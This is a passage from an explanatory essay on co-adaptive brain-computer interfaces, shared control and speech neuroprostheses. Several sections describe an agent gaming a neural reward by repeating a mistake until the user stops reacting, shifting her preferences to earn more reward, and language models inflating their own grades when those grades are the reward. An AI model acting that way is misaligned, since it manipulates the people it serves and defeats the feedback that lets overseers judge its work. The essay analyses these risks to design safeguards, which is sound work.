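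*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of interfaces that turn brain activity into speech, describes learning by both the user and the decoder. Users can learn to control even a fixed decoder, but only with patterns of brain activity that it can read. Decoders have to adjust to changes in the recording and in the user's fatigue, medication, motivation and strategy. When both adapt at once, learning can go faster, but the loop between them can become unstable. It also becomes hard to tell whether an improvement came from the user's control, the decoder's updates or stronger built-in assumptions, such as a language model's predictions of the next word.

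### Two learners who correct the same mistake

Suppose that a cursor keeps stopping short of its target. The user pushes harder, the decoder raises its amplification, and the cursor overshoots. Both then cut back, and it falls short again. Merel, Fox and colleagues (2013), in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, modelled the user and the decoder as two agents in one control problem. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, modelled them as players in a game, each with a cost to minimise. In one dimension, the user multiplies the target position τ by E to produce a signal, and the decoder multiplies that signal by D to place the cursor. Their costs are

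user: (τ − DEτ)² + λ₁E²

decoder: (τ − DEτ)² + λ₂D²

Both cost functions include the cursor's error. The user's also includes her effort, and the decoder's includes a penalty on large values of D, which Madduri calls decoder effort.

If τ is 1 and both penalties are 0.5, the pair can settle with E and D at about 0.71. Suppose each learner adjusts by the slope of its own cost times a learning rate η. Every step then multiplies a small distance from that point by |1 − 2η|. At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance shrinks by a fifth each step. At 0.9 it shrinks just as fast, but the learners overshoot every time. At 1.1 it grows by a fifth. With both penalties at 0.2, the learning rate must stay below about 0.6, instead of 1, for the pair to settle, because one learner's overshoot now also disturbs the other's adjustment.

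The penalties also determine how the user and decoder divide the work. If the user's penalty stays at 0.2 and the designer doubles the decoder's from 0.2 to 0.4, D falls from 0.89 to 0.71 and E rises from 0.89 to 1.01. The user works harder, without being asked to, because the decoder amplifies less.

### An interface that changed how hard people worked

Madduri tested these predictions on 14 people, using signals from muscles rather than the brain. Sixty-four electrodes on the forearm recorded the muscles' electrical activity (electromyography, or EMG), and a decoder turned it into cursor velocity. Participants tried to keep the cursor on a moving target in 16 five-minute trials.

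Each trial began with a random decoder. About every 20 seconds, the software worked out which decoder would have minimised the cost function over the preceding 20 seconds and blended it with the current one. The decoder kept either 75 per cent (slow) or 25 per cent (fast) of its old values at each update. The penalty on decoder effort was either 100 or 1,000. The two speeds, two penalties and two kinds of starting decoder made eight combinations, and every participant went through all of them twice.

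People tracked the target better with a decoder that adapted slowly than with one that adapted fast (p = 0.0001). By Madduri's estimate, the way they controlled the cursor also changed more during the trials with the slow decoder. The fast decoder may have changed too quickly for people to learn it.

The higher penalty made the decoder amplify the muscle signals less, as intended, and participants' estimated effort rose. Tracking did not differ detectably between the two penalties (p = 0.33), as expected, because Madduri had chosen values that would not affect tracking error. When the decoder amplified more, some participants relaxed and kept the cursor at about the same speed, some kept up their effort and let the cursor move faster, and others did a bit of both. Madduri suggests that these differences reflect personal preferences about effort and speed.

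The research appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. A university news article, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), quotes Sam Burden, one of the two senior researchers, on using such an interface in rehabilitation to elicit muscle activity that would be hard to ask for. Burden also says "we're making devices that adapt to you", which is true, but in his team's experiment the people adapted too. A patient in rehabilitation presumably shares the therapist's goal, but users of a consumer product, such as Meta's EMG wristband, may never learn what its decoder encourages them to do. Meta's research division helped fund the study.

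### Did the people change?

Madduri estimated how each person turned what she saw on the screen into muscle activity by fitting a linear relation to 20 seconds of data at a time. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that such an estimate also depends on the situations that arise in those 20 seconds, which the decoder affects.

Suppose a woman always tenses a muscle by 1 unit when the cursor is 1 centimetre off and by 1.5 units when it is 2 centimetres off. The fitted slope is 1 unit per centimetre with a good decoder, when most errors are about 1 centimetre, but 0.75 with a bad decoder, when most are about 2 centimetres. She seems a quarter less responsive with the bad decoder, although she follows the same rule with both.

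Waggoner's formal proof shows that the method can also miss a real change. It constructs a user whose rule changes in ways that cancel out within each stretch of data, so the estimate stays constant. The method reports a change that never happened only if the user's rule is not a straight line, as with this woman, or if something else distorts the fit, which is quite likely with real muscles.

One of Madduri's results holds despite the objection. People did better in the second block of eight trials than in the first, although both blocks contained the same eight conditions. Every trial started from a random decoder, so the participants must have learned something, even if it was only how to follow the target. The finding about effort is less certain. The penalty changed the combined behaviour of user and decoder, but the estimates don't prove that people adopted a different rule. Waggoner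 suggests adding small random changes to the decoder and measuring how users respond, or running longer experiments that restart the decoder less often.

### Mistakes that no longer surprise

When an agent's reward comes from a person's reactions, it can get more reward by changing those reactions instead of improving its work. The simplest way is to repeat the same mistake until the person expects it and reacts to it less.

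Unexpected and rare outcomes drew stronger brain responses in the guessing and gambling experiments described earlier. Connie Duncan-Johnson and Emanuel Donchin showed in 1977 that the P300, a positive wave about a third of a second after an event, shrinks as the event becomes more probable. ErrPs often have a positive peak at about that time, so they probably also shrink when errors become common. Ehrlich and Cheng's recordings would allow a direct comparison, because their robot erred more often in some blocks than in others.

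ErrPs also appear to last. Ricardo Chavarriaga and Millán reported in 2010 that people's responses to a cursor's errors were stable over periods from 50 to more than 600 days. But people can't learn to expect a particular error when errors come at random, whereas a robot that always clips the same corner is more predictable.

None of this shows how quickly the response to one repeated mistake fades, so the rate in this example is an assumption. Each time the arm brushes past a bottle, it saves time worth 0.3. The penalty from the woman's surprise is 1 the first time and shrinks by 30 per cent with each repetition, so after n repetitions it is 0.7ⁿ.

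| Repetitions so far | Penalty | Reward including the time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.49 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.24 | +0.06 |
| 5 | 0.17 | +0.13 |

After five repetitions, the penalty for the bad action is about 17 per cent of what it was at first. If the careful route earns 0, brushing past has become the better choice, although the user dislikes it as much as ever. The penalties never total more than 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, times the first one, however many times the arm repeats the action.

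The outcome depends on how the agent learns. An agent that drops an action after a single bad result never gets past the first row. One that keeps experimenting and ranks actions by their average reward so far would switch to brushing past after eleven tries, if her surprise did not recover between them. An agent that can predict how her reactions will fade has a reason to make the mistake on purpose, because it would lose at most 3.3 now and gain 0.3 on every later delivery.

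The example also assumes that the decoder detects only surprise. If 60 per cent of the first penalty reflected disapproval, and disapproval did not fade, the penalty after five repetitions would still be 0.67, and brushing past would never be worthwhile. This is a practical reason to develop classifiers that separate valence from salience, like those Krol and colleagues compared.

The penalty on a surprising improvement fades in the same way. Suppose the arm finds a new route that the woman would like and that is worth 0.2 more per delivery than the old one. If it startles her as much as the near miss did, the arm must try the new route 17 times before its average overtakes the old one's. An agent that stops trying sooner will keep to the route she is used to and receive a good neural reward for it.

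A user's preferences can change, as well as how strongly she reacts. Suppose she wanted ten centimetres of clearance but the arm always leaves five, and each day her preferred distance moves a tenth of the remaining way towards five. After three weeks she wants about 5.5 centimetres. Offering her a choice between a wide path and a narrow one would help show whether her preference has changed or only her reaction has faded. If she still picks the wide path, she has only got used to the narrow one.

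In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender system, for example, can change what its users like or drive some of them away, and then score better with those who remain. In their experiments, adding an outer layer of learning that tunes how the system learns could lead it to exploit such shifts. A designer who tries several versions of the robot arm and keeps the one with the best neural reward does something similar by hand, and may select the version that best dulls its users' reactions.

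### Tampering with the sensor and changing the person

Reward tampering is a form of reward hacking in which an agent interferes with the measurement that produces its reward. Researchers also call it wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves and neglected food.

Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. The grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the models still graded themselves but an external score determined the reward. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised news articles for a reward it set itself, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed near 0.05. The external score was about 0.20 when it determined the reward.

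Self-grades on this task exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when they counted as the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Tying the reward to the grade therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. (The external score measured overlap in wording with a reference summary. Even a good summary can score far below 1 on that, so the 0.55 probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence.)

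The robot arm would be tampering if it learned to nudge the electrode cable and the decoder classified the resulting noise as approval. Keeping the arm away from the cable would prevent this. Habituation is harder to rule out. Africa and Ting call an action "task-focused" if it affects the measurement only through the state of the world. Getting a woman used to near misses fits that definition, because her expectations are part of the world and the EEG records them correctly. A barrier between the arm and the measurement can't prevent habituation, because the EEG measures her, and the arm has to affect her to be useful.

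| What the agent does | What changes | Would exact recording of her reactions stop it? | Would she still object if asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudges the electrode cable | The recording | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats a mistake until she expects it | Her surprise | No | Yes |
| Plays soothing music while moving roughly | Her mood | No | Probably |
| Accustoms her to narrow gaps | Her preference | No | No |

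A better sensor solves only the problem in the top row. Asking her reveals the problems in the next two rows. If her preference has changed, she will sincerely approve of what the arm does. Whether it has served her well then depends on whether it should be judged by her earlier preference or her current one.

### Which version of the user should count

Micah Carroll and colleagues modelled this problem mathematically, and Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarise and build on their model in *Constructive Alignment*. The model treats the person's preferences, θ, as part of the state, alongside the positions of the arm and the bottles. An action can then change both the world and the preferences she will use to judge it.

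Suppose the arm works with the woman for ten weeks. If it always leaves ten centimetres of clearance, she goes on wanting ten. If it always leaves five, she dislikes that for the first week and prefers it from then on. Each week scores 1 if the clearance is what she wants, according to the version of her whose preferences are used to judge. Each week at five centimetres scores another 0.2 because the narrower path allows faster deliveries.

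| Who judges | Always ten centimetres | Always five centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| The woman at the start | 10 | 2 |
| The woman as she is each week | 10 | 11 |
| The woman at the end | 10 | 12 |

Existing training methods favour one version of the person over another. According to Kanwal and Tran, learning from demonstrations favours her early preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback favours her later ratings, and recommender systems favour whatever engages her at the moment.

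Judging by her initial preferences protects them from being worn down. But she may have asked for ten centimetres only because she didn't yet know how steady the arm was. If she now knows better, an arm that still follows her original preference wastes her time.

Judging the agent each week by what she wants that week lets her revise her opinion. It also gives the agent an incentive to change her opinion, since the faster deliveries add more reward than one unhappy week takes away. An agent that looks only one week ahead has no such incentive, because the wide path then gives a reward of 1 and the narrow one 0.2. But it also neglects delayed benefits that she would want, and it can still change her by accident.

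By the end of the ten weeks she approves of what the arm did. She would also approve if it had successfully manipulated her, so we can't tell from her approval alone whether it did.

Carroll and colleagues also considered a criterion that avoids choosing between versions of the person. Under it, the agent may adopt only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every preference the person might come to have. If inaction here means keeping the ten centimetres, the narrow path fails, because the woman at the start would score it 2 and not 10. The same rule would stop a piano teacher from assigning scales to a pupil who hates them now but will be glad of them later. Inaction always passes the test, and Kanwal and Tran object that an agent following the criterion in real situations would probably often do nothing.

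### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose to let a system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only within limits on how it changes her. They suggest five:

- Her immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values should not come into lasting conflict.
- At the end, she should still endorse how things went.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast because of the system.
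- The system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

For the limit on how far preferences may move, they compare the agent's policy π with a baseline policy π₀, which might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The influence at time t is the distance between the preferences one would expect under each,

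Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

and a policy is acceptable only if no single Δ(t) exceeds a maximum and their sum stays within a budget B. In the ten-week example, the narrow path changes her preferred clearance by five centimetres within a week, so a maximum of one centimetre would rule it out.

This is the most concrete of the answers, but the formula has odd consequences. Because it adds up the distance at every step, a lasting shift of half a centimetre uses up a budget of 5 in ten weeks, even if she never changes again. It also compares averages, so it would assign no influence to an agent that was certain to change her but equally likely to make her more cautious or more careless by the same amount. Averaging the distances between individual outcomes would fix that.

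The baseline matters even more. For the woman who is trying to quit smoking, minimal intervention might leave her craving as strong as it is, so an assistant that weakened it would use up its budget by helping her. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate in cases such as addiction, and that somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements. They also leave the tolerances and measurement methods open. Until someone can measure a person's preferences well enough to apply the formula, designers could use a cruder limit on what the arm does, such as letting it reduce the clearance by no more than half a centimetre a week, and only after the woman agrees.

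### Fixed decoders and explicit checks

If performance improves while both the decoder and the policy are frozen, the improvement probably came from the user. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) give a theoretical argument for freezing the decoder. Under their model's assumptions, co-adaptation can't do better than the best fixed decoder combined with the best possible learning by the user. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) concludes that co-adaptive learning can outperform a fixed decoder under mild assumptions. The two results need not conflict, because a fixed decoder may be much worse than the best one, which designers rarely know in advance.

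Performance often declines from session to session when the decoder does not follow changes in the signal. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the decoder during each session, update it between sessions and keep the old versions for comparison. But a frozen decoder does not correct for habituation and may make the problem worse. It was trained on the user's responses to mistakes that were still new, so it will classify a weaker disapproval response as approval.

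The system can also stop occasionally and let the woman choose between two paths. In the repetition example, her neural penalty drops to 17 per cent but her choice stays the same, which shows that she has got used to the mistake. If her choices change too, the designers can compare them with those she made before training.

However, asking people what they prefer can influence their answers. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they had to choose, rate or price the options. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preference was weak. These findings are a reason to ask seldom and in the same form each time, but the answers are still much better evidence than a fading brain response.

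### An agent that is unsure what the user wants

The habituation problem arises because the agent tries to maximise the person's reaction. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues set out in 2016, the person and the machine share one reward function, R(s, a₁, a₂, θ), where a₁ and a₂ are their actions and θ represents what the person wants. Only she knows θ, so the machine has to infer it, and it treats her reactions as evidence about the reward rather than as the reward itself. Her effort would also lower the machine's reward, because the two share it, whereas the decoder in Madduri's game had its own cost function and could leave the work to the user.

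Suppose that the arm starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that she minds near misses. If she minds, the decoder reports an error after 80 per cent of fresh near misses. If she doesn't, it reports one after 20 per cent. When the decoder reports nothing, the probability that she minds drops to

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 20 per cent

After five repetitions, by the earlier assumption, only 17 per cent of the difference between those rates remains, so the decoder would report an error in only 30 per cent of cases even if she minded. An arm that allows for this and again starts at 50 per cent gets

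0.7/(0.7 + 0.8) = 47 per cent

An arm that allows for habituation learns almost nothing when the user doesn't react. Suppose a near miss is worth 1 if she doesn't mind and −1 if she does, and asking first subtracts 0.3. This arm estimates a 47 per cent chance that she minds, so going ahead is worth about 0.07 and asking first about 0.23, and it asks. An arm that ignores habituation puts the chance at 20 per cent, so going ahead is worth 0.6 and asking 0.5, and it goes ahead without asking. The arm that allows for habituation also has no reason to repeat a mistake until she stops reacting, because it would gain nothing from her lack of reaction.

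All of this requires a correct model of how her reactions work. The standard game also treats θ as fixed. Kanwal and Tran criticise this family of methods for assuming a single objective whose authority never changes. If her tastes shift, the machine has to decide whether to follow her old θ or her new one, and being uncertain about what she wants doesn't settle that choice.

Mistakes about the rate of fading are easier to deal with because one kind is more harmful than the other. If the designers assume that surprise fades by 30 per cent per repetition when it hardly fades at all, the arm asks some unnecessary questions. But if they assume that it doesn't fade when it does, the arm treats her lack of surprise as consent. Designers who don't know the rate should therefore assume that it is high.

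## Dividing control between a user and an AI assistant

An active BCI lets a user tell a robot arm where to go, so the arm does not have to infer her wishes from her fading reactions. But her commands are slow and full of errors, so engineers often add an AI assistant that helps to complete the movement. In this arrangement, called shared control, the user's signal and the assistant jointly determine the output. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found explicit discussion of shared control in 18 papers, 27 per cent of those it covered. Some of the devices act on their own only to stop in an emergency or avoid obstacles, while others steer themselves for part of the way.

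### Blending and goal inference

The simplest design, blending, takes a weighted average of two commands:

output = (1 − w) × user command + w × assistant command

The device follows only the user's command when w is 0 and only the assistant's when w is 1. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes this formula as the de facto standard in shared control. Choosing w is difficult because, as *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) points out, the right weight depends on the task, on the user's skill, intentions and preferences, and on how uncertain the robot's plan is.

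In the other main design, goal inference, the assistant estimates which target the user has in mind and carries out the movement itself. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) compares the difference to parallel and series wiring. Blending combines the user's and assistant's commands in parallel. In the series alternative, the user's input shapes the assistant's command, and only that command reaches the robot. The user has the least control in systems, described in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, in which a single detected mental state, such as an imagined movement, triggers an entire pre-programmed action.

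Many systems use both designs. Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, worked with two people with tetraplegia who controlled a robot arm through electrodes implanted in the brain. The assistance goes through four steps:

1. A camera system finds the objects on the table.
2. The software compares the hand's path so far with the direct path to each object, and selects the object the user is most likely to want.
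3. It plans a grasp that suits the direction of approach.
4. It blends the user's command with this plan, and w rises as the software becomes more confident of the goal.

The second step assumes that people head fairly directly for what they want. If the hand started at S and is now at E, the path counts against an object at G according to the detour it would have been:

P(path | G) ∝ exp(−detour), where detour = |SE| + |EG| − |SG|

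Suppose the hand has moved straight towards a cup, which would be a detour of 2 units for someone who wanted the jug. If the cup and the jug were equally likely targets at first, the odds are now e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of the cup.

The assistant also influences the hand's path, so a wrong early guess can pull the hand towards the wrong object, and that movement then looks like evidence for the guess. To address this, Muelling and colleagues gave the user more weight when her command differed strongly from the assistant's plan, so that she could break away from it. They also set a minimum weight for each user. Both participants did significantly better with assistance on adapted rehabilitation tests, and some tasks became possible that had not been before.

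Muraoka, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation*, also made w depend on confidence in the estimated goal. They tested this with input that imitated the sparse, noisy commands of a BCI. Their robot hit fewer obstacles in every experiment. With human participants, its paths became shorter mainly when the commands were sparsest and noisiest.

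### The UCLA copilots

In September 2025, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a test of AI assistants, which they call copilots, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), four people took part wearing EEG caps. Three had no motor impairments and one was paralysed from the waist down. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other they directed a robot arm to move four blocks to marked places on a table.

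An EEG decoder can pick up eye movements as well as intended leg or hand movements, and someone who only looks at a target would then seem to be commanding the cursor. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Lee and colleagues guarded against this by showing training prompts such as "Left Leg" at any of eight places on the screen, so that the direction of the participant's gaze did not indicate the correct command. The paper's supplement reports that the decoder's internal state did not reliably indicate where the prompt had been.

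With the copilot, unimpaired participants hit cursor targets 2.1 times as fast and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He could not complete the four-block task without the copilot. With it, he took about six and a half minutes, and the review gives his success rate as 93 per cent. This is presumably 26 of the 28 blocks across his seven attempts, since no number of complete sequences out of seven comes to 93 per cent.

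The supplement also lists successes for a shorter task, with one block and one destination per trial:

| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The arm's copilot had a good deal of information about the possible targets. A camera and an image-recognition model searched the table for small cubes and for the crosses that marked their destinations. Whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of an available block or cross, it picked up or put down a block automatically, so the participant did not have to line up the gripper or close it. The participant still had to bring the arm to the right block, and neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 centimetres apart. Apparently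 the copilot had no information about which block or cross was the correct one, and participants sometimes put a block on the wrong cross. The cursor's targets were also predictable, because they were always at eight evenly spaced points on a circle.

The copilot also needs a usable brain signal. The team tried the system for a day with two other people with spinal cord injuries, but stopped because the participants' EEG did not distinguish attempted leg movements well enough.

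### What the weight leaves out

Muelling and colleagues mistakenly describe the user's weight in the blend as "the amount of control given to the user", though this is a natural reading of the formula.

One reason is that the two commands can differ in size. Suppose the assistant's weight, w, is 0.2 and the user's is 0.8. The user commands 1 centimetre per second to the left, and the assistant commands 10 to the right. The arm then moves right at 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 centimetres per second, against the user's command, even though she has four times the assistant's weight.

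The more important reason is that the assistant's command can depend on the user's signal. If u is the signal and a(u) the assistant's command, a small change in u changes the output by

(1 − w) + w · a′(u)

times that change, where a′(u) is the rate at which the assistant's command responds. The weight appears in the formula, but a′(u) is a property of the assistant that no value of w reveals. At w = 1 the first term vanishes and the user may still determine everything through the second.

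Suppose a woman wants one of two cups. The assistant makes every movement, so w is 1, and by that measure she has no control. The decoder identifies her choice correctly 70 per cent of the time, and the assistant always reaches the cup it aims for, so she gets the cup she wants in 70 per cent of trials. If the experimenters replace her signal with noise, and she wants each cup equally often, success drops to 50 per cent.

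She contributed the missing 20 points, which are 40 per cent of the distance between guessing and perfect success. Her signal conveys about 0.12 bits per choice, out of the 1 bit needed to pick between two cups. Her share is therefore more than the zero suggested by the weight, but less than the 70 per cent that the success rate might suggest.

### Testing the user's share

Replacing the user's brain signal with noise shows whether she has influence. The noise should resemble her real signal, so her own recordings in shuffled order would work. If the assistant performs just as well on the shuffled recordings, her signal did not contribute to its success. If performance drops, the outcome depends on her signal, but she has control only if the outcome also follows her goal when she changes it.

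To test for control, the experimenters reverse her goal. They keep the cups, the assistant and the starting position the same, and have her want the right cup where she previously wanted the left. They can then work out how much her goal matters:

P(arm goes left | she wants left) − P(arm goes left | she wants right)

This difference is 1 under perfect control and 0 if the arm ignores her.

The value can be low even when the success rate is high. Suppose she has wanted the left cup nine times out of ten in the past, and the assistant takes this into account. When the decoder outputs "right", its 70 per cent accuracy gives odds of 7 to 3 for the right cup, but her past choices give odds of 9 to 1 for the left. Multiplying the two gives odds of 27 to 7 for the left cup. When the decoder outputs "left", the odds for the left cup are higher still. An assistant designed to succeed as often as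 possible therefore goes left every time. The table compares it with two other assistants that use the same decoder.

| Assistant | Success when she wants left | Success when she wants right | Overall success (90 per cent of goals are left) | Difference her goal makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the decoder | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.4 |
| Goes left on half of the "right" readings as well | 85% | 35% | 80% | 0.2 |
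| Always goes left | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 |

Ranking the three assistants by overall success reverses their ranking by control. If a laboratory published only the third assistant's overall success rate of 90 per cent, its interface would seem to be the best of the three.

She can recover some control if the assistant lets her repeat herself. If errors are independent, three "right" readings in a row favour the right cup by about 12.7 to 1, which outweighs her record. She can then get the unusual cup, though it takes more effort than getting the usual one.

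Another test is to give the user a goal that the assistant does not expect, such as the spoon that lies between the cups. If the assistant's list contains only cups, it will take her to a cup however well the decoder works. The earlier tests would not reveal this, because both use only goals on the list. With the UCLA arm, an experimenter could ask a participant to put a block on the bare table halfway between two crosses, about 6 centimetres from each and well outside the range of the automatic release. The experimenter could also ask for a route directly over an unwanted block, which the arm would presumably pick up.

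Smarter inference does not always help. In four of the paralysed participant's seven sequences, the copilot acted on a block or cross only if it ranked first on a score based on distance and direction of movement. Under this rule, the arm twice failed to put down a block at a cross he had reached and once picked up the wrong block. Each error delayed him by between 5 and 18 seconds.

The counts from the shorter task give a rough estimate of how much the UCLA participants contributed. The four blocks and four crosses made 16 combinations. If the prompts covered them equally, an arm that ignored the participant would choose correctly in about 2 of 32 trials, even if it always finished in time. The paralysed participant succeeded in 10 of 32. Chance alone would produce a result that good about once in 60,000 experiments, so he was clearly directing the arm, although he had never succeeded without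 the copilot. The calculation doesn't show whether he could have reached a goal outside the list.

### Language models in speech BCIs

An interface that turns attempted speech into text has a much longer list of targets, and its assistant is a language model, a program that estimates how probable a sequence of words is. In general form, the system looks for the sentence with the highest value of

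P(sentence | signal) ∝ P(signal | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor on the right is the neural evidence, which measures how well the recorded activity fits the sentence. The second comes from the language model and does not depend on the recorded activity.

Suppose a man tries to say "Call my sitter". The neural evidence favours "sitter" over "sister" by 3 to 1, but the language model, trained on what people usually write, favours "sister" by 9 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 3 in favour of "sister", so the system outputs "Call my sister" and assigns it a probability of 75 per cent. Engineers can reduce the language model's influence by raising its probabilities to a power λ below 1. At λ = 0.5, the language model favours "sister" by only 3 to 1, and the two sentences tie.

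If both sets of odds are accurate, the language model raises accuracy in such cases from one in four, using the neural evidence alone, to three in four. But this man wanted the sitter, and the output will name his sister whenever his signal is no clearer than that. He would need neural evidence of more than 9 to 1 to say something unusual, but almost none to say something ordinary. Listeners can't detect the error, because the wrong sentence is as fluent as the right one.

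Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) note in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* that neural activity was the only input to their language models, which rules out hidden help from a microphone. The models still contribute what they learned from text, so it is useful that the team also measured errors in phonemes, the sound units of speech, before any language model processed them.

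### Two years with a speech interface

The participant in that study, Casey Harrell, can no longer walk, use his hands or speak intelligibly because he has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed over nearly two years.

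Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which phoneme he is attempting. A first language model assembles the phonemes into words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. When he finishes, a large language model rescores the most likely sentences. Since about a year after the operation, it has also taken recent sentences into account. This should help when he continues a topic, but an uncorrected wrong sentence may influence the next one.

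When Harrell repeated sentences shown on a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2 per cent of the words right. A language model could not have achieved this by guessing, because it had no access to the prompts. Given noise instead of his brain signals, it might still produce fluent sentences, but they would hardly ever match the ones on the screen. The copying task therefore works much like the noise test, and he passes it easily.

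In daily life he used the system for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words per minute. (Card and colleagues write that no researcher was present during these hours, but their daily averages suggest that about 300 of them date from the early months, when a research assistant had to attend.) Harrell rated the sentences himself:

| Harrell's rating | Share of sentences |
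|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited them | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

The sentences averaged about 11 words. If errors occurred independently, getting 53 per cent of sentences entirely right would mean getting about 94 per cent of words right, well below the 99.2 per cent in the copying task. Much of the home use came before the newest decoder. Harrell also came to prefer mouthing words silently, which is faster and less tiring but was less accurate in the copying task (96.5 per cent). In conversation he could say whatever he liked, including things a language model would not expect.

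His comments support this last explanation. In the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), he attributes most of the completely wrong sentences to "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". He adds that the decoder works much better with more than two or three words of context.

Harrell can correct a sentence before the computer reads it aloud or types it. At first he could only choose among the five most likely sentences. Later versions let him replace single words with others from a list, ask for new suggestions, and insert or delete words. In the 23,566 sentences he edited, he changed 12.7 per cent of the words. He estimates that when he tries to fix a faulty sentence, he gets it completely right about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. He often doesn't try when the output is hopeless.

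The suggested replacements are words that fit the context, so the list may leave out an unusual word he wants for the same reason the decoder missed it. But he can spell a word letter by letter through the speech decoder, or type it on an on-screen keyboard that he operates with his eyes or the cursor. With the keyboard, he can write "sitter" even if a language model assigns it a very low probability.

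His ratings also affect later versions of the decoder, because the team trains them on the copied sentences and on those from daily use that he has confirmed as correct. He was told to rate strictly, down to the difference between "cat" and "cats". If he accepted a near miss as correct, later decoders would learn to treat the language model's wording as what he had tried to say.

### Whether assistance enlarges control

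In the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), Lee argues that a wearable system with a copilot could give paralysed people back autonomy that has been out of their reach. The bioengineer Eduardo Fernández says in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that the assistance comes "without taking control away from the user", but cautions that the study had only one patient and did not use everyday tasks.

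There is good evidence that AI assistance enlarges what users can do. The paralysed participant moved no blocks without the copilot and ten with it, and they were the right blocks. Harrell had previously typed about 6 words per minute, using a mouse that he moved with his head. It matters little that the copilot closes the gripper. People with working hands don't plan the movement of each finger either, and a person who decides which cup she gets has control over what matters to her.

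The opposing worry is that the assistant's guesses replace the user's choices. The "sitter" example shows how this happens without any malfunction, so Fernández's claim is too strong as a general statement. An assistant gives the user more control over the goals on its list, at least the common ones, and can take away control over the rest. How much control she loses depends on what she could do without it. The paralysed participant had no success in the block task without the copilot, so he had very little control to lose in that task. The third unimpaired participant placed 12 of 32 blocks unaided, and could presumably have put some of them where there was no cross.

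Bypassing the assistant can make a user harder to understand. Harrell also tried a system that turns his brain signals into a synthetic voice within 10 milliseconds, which leaves no time for a language model to revise the sentence. According to the newsletter The Compute Optimist, the system reproduced two features of speech that text conveys poorly, the rising pitch of a question with 90.5 per cent accuracy and the emphasis on particular words with 95.7 per cent. But listeners who wrote down what they heard got a median of 44 per cent of the words wrong. In Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell still lists a real-time voice among the three improvements he wants.

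An interface can offer more than one way to divide control. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, built a kitchen system with three levels, from assisted manual control to full automation. Harrell can switch off his interface's filter for bad language. If a user can turn the assistance down whenever she likes, she keeps the control she had without it and gains whatever it adds.

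But the switch has to work when the assistant is wrong. Harrell operates his correction screen mostly with an eye tracker, which does not depend on the speech decoder. Someone who could no longer move her eyes would have to use the decoder to report its own errors, and her report would pass through the same language model as the misread sentence.

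## Feeling in control and being in control

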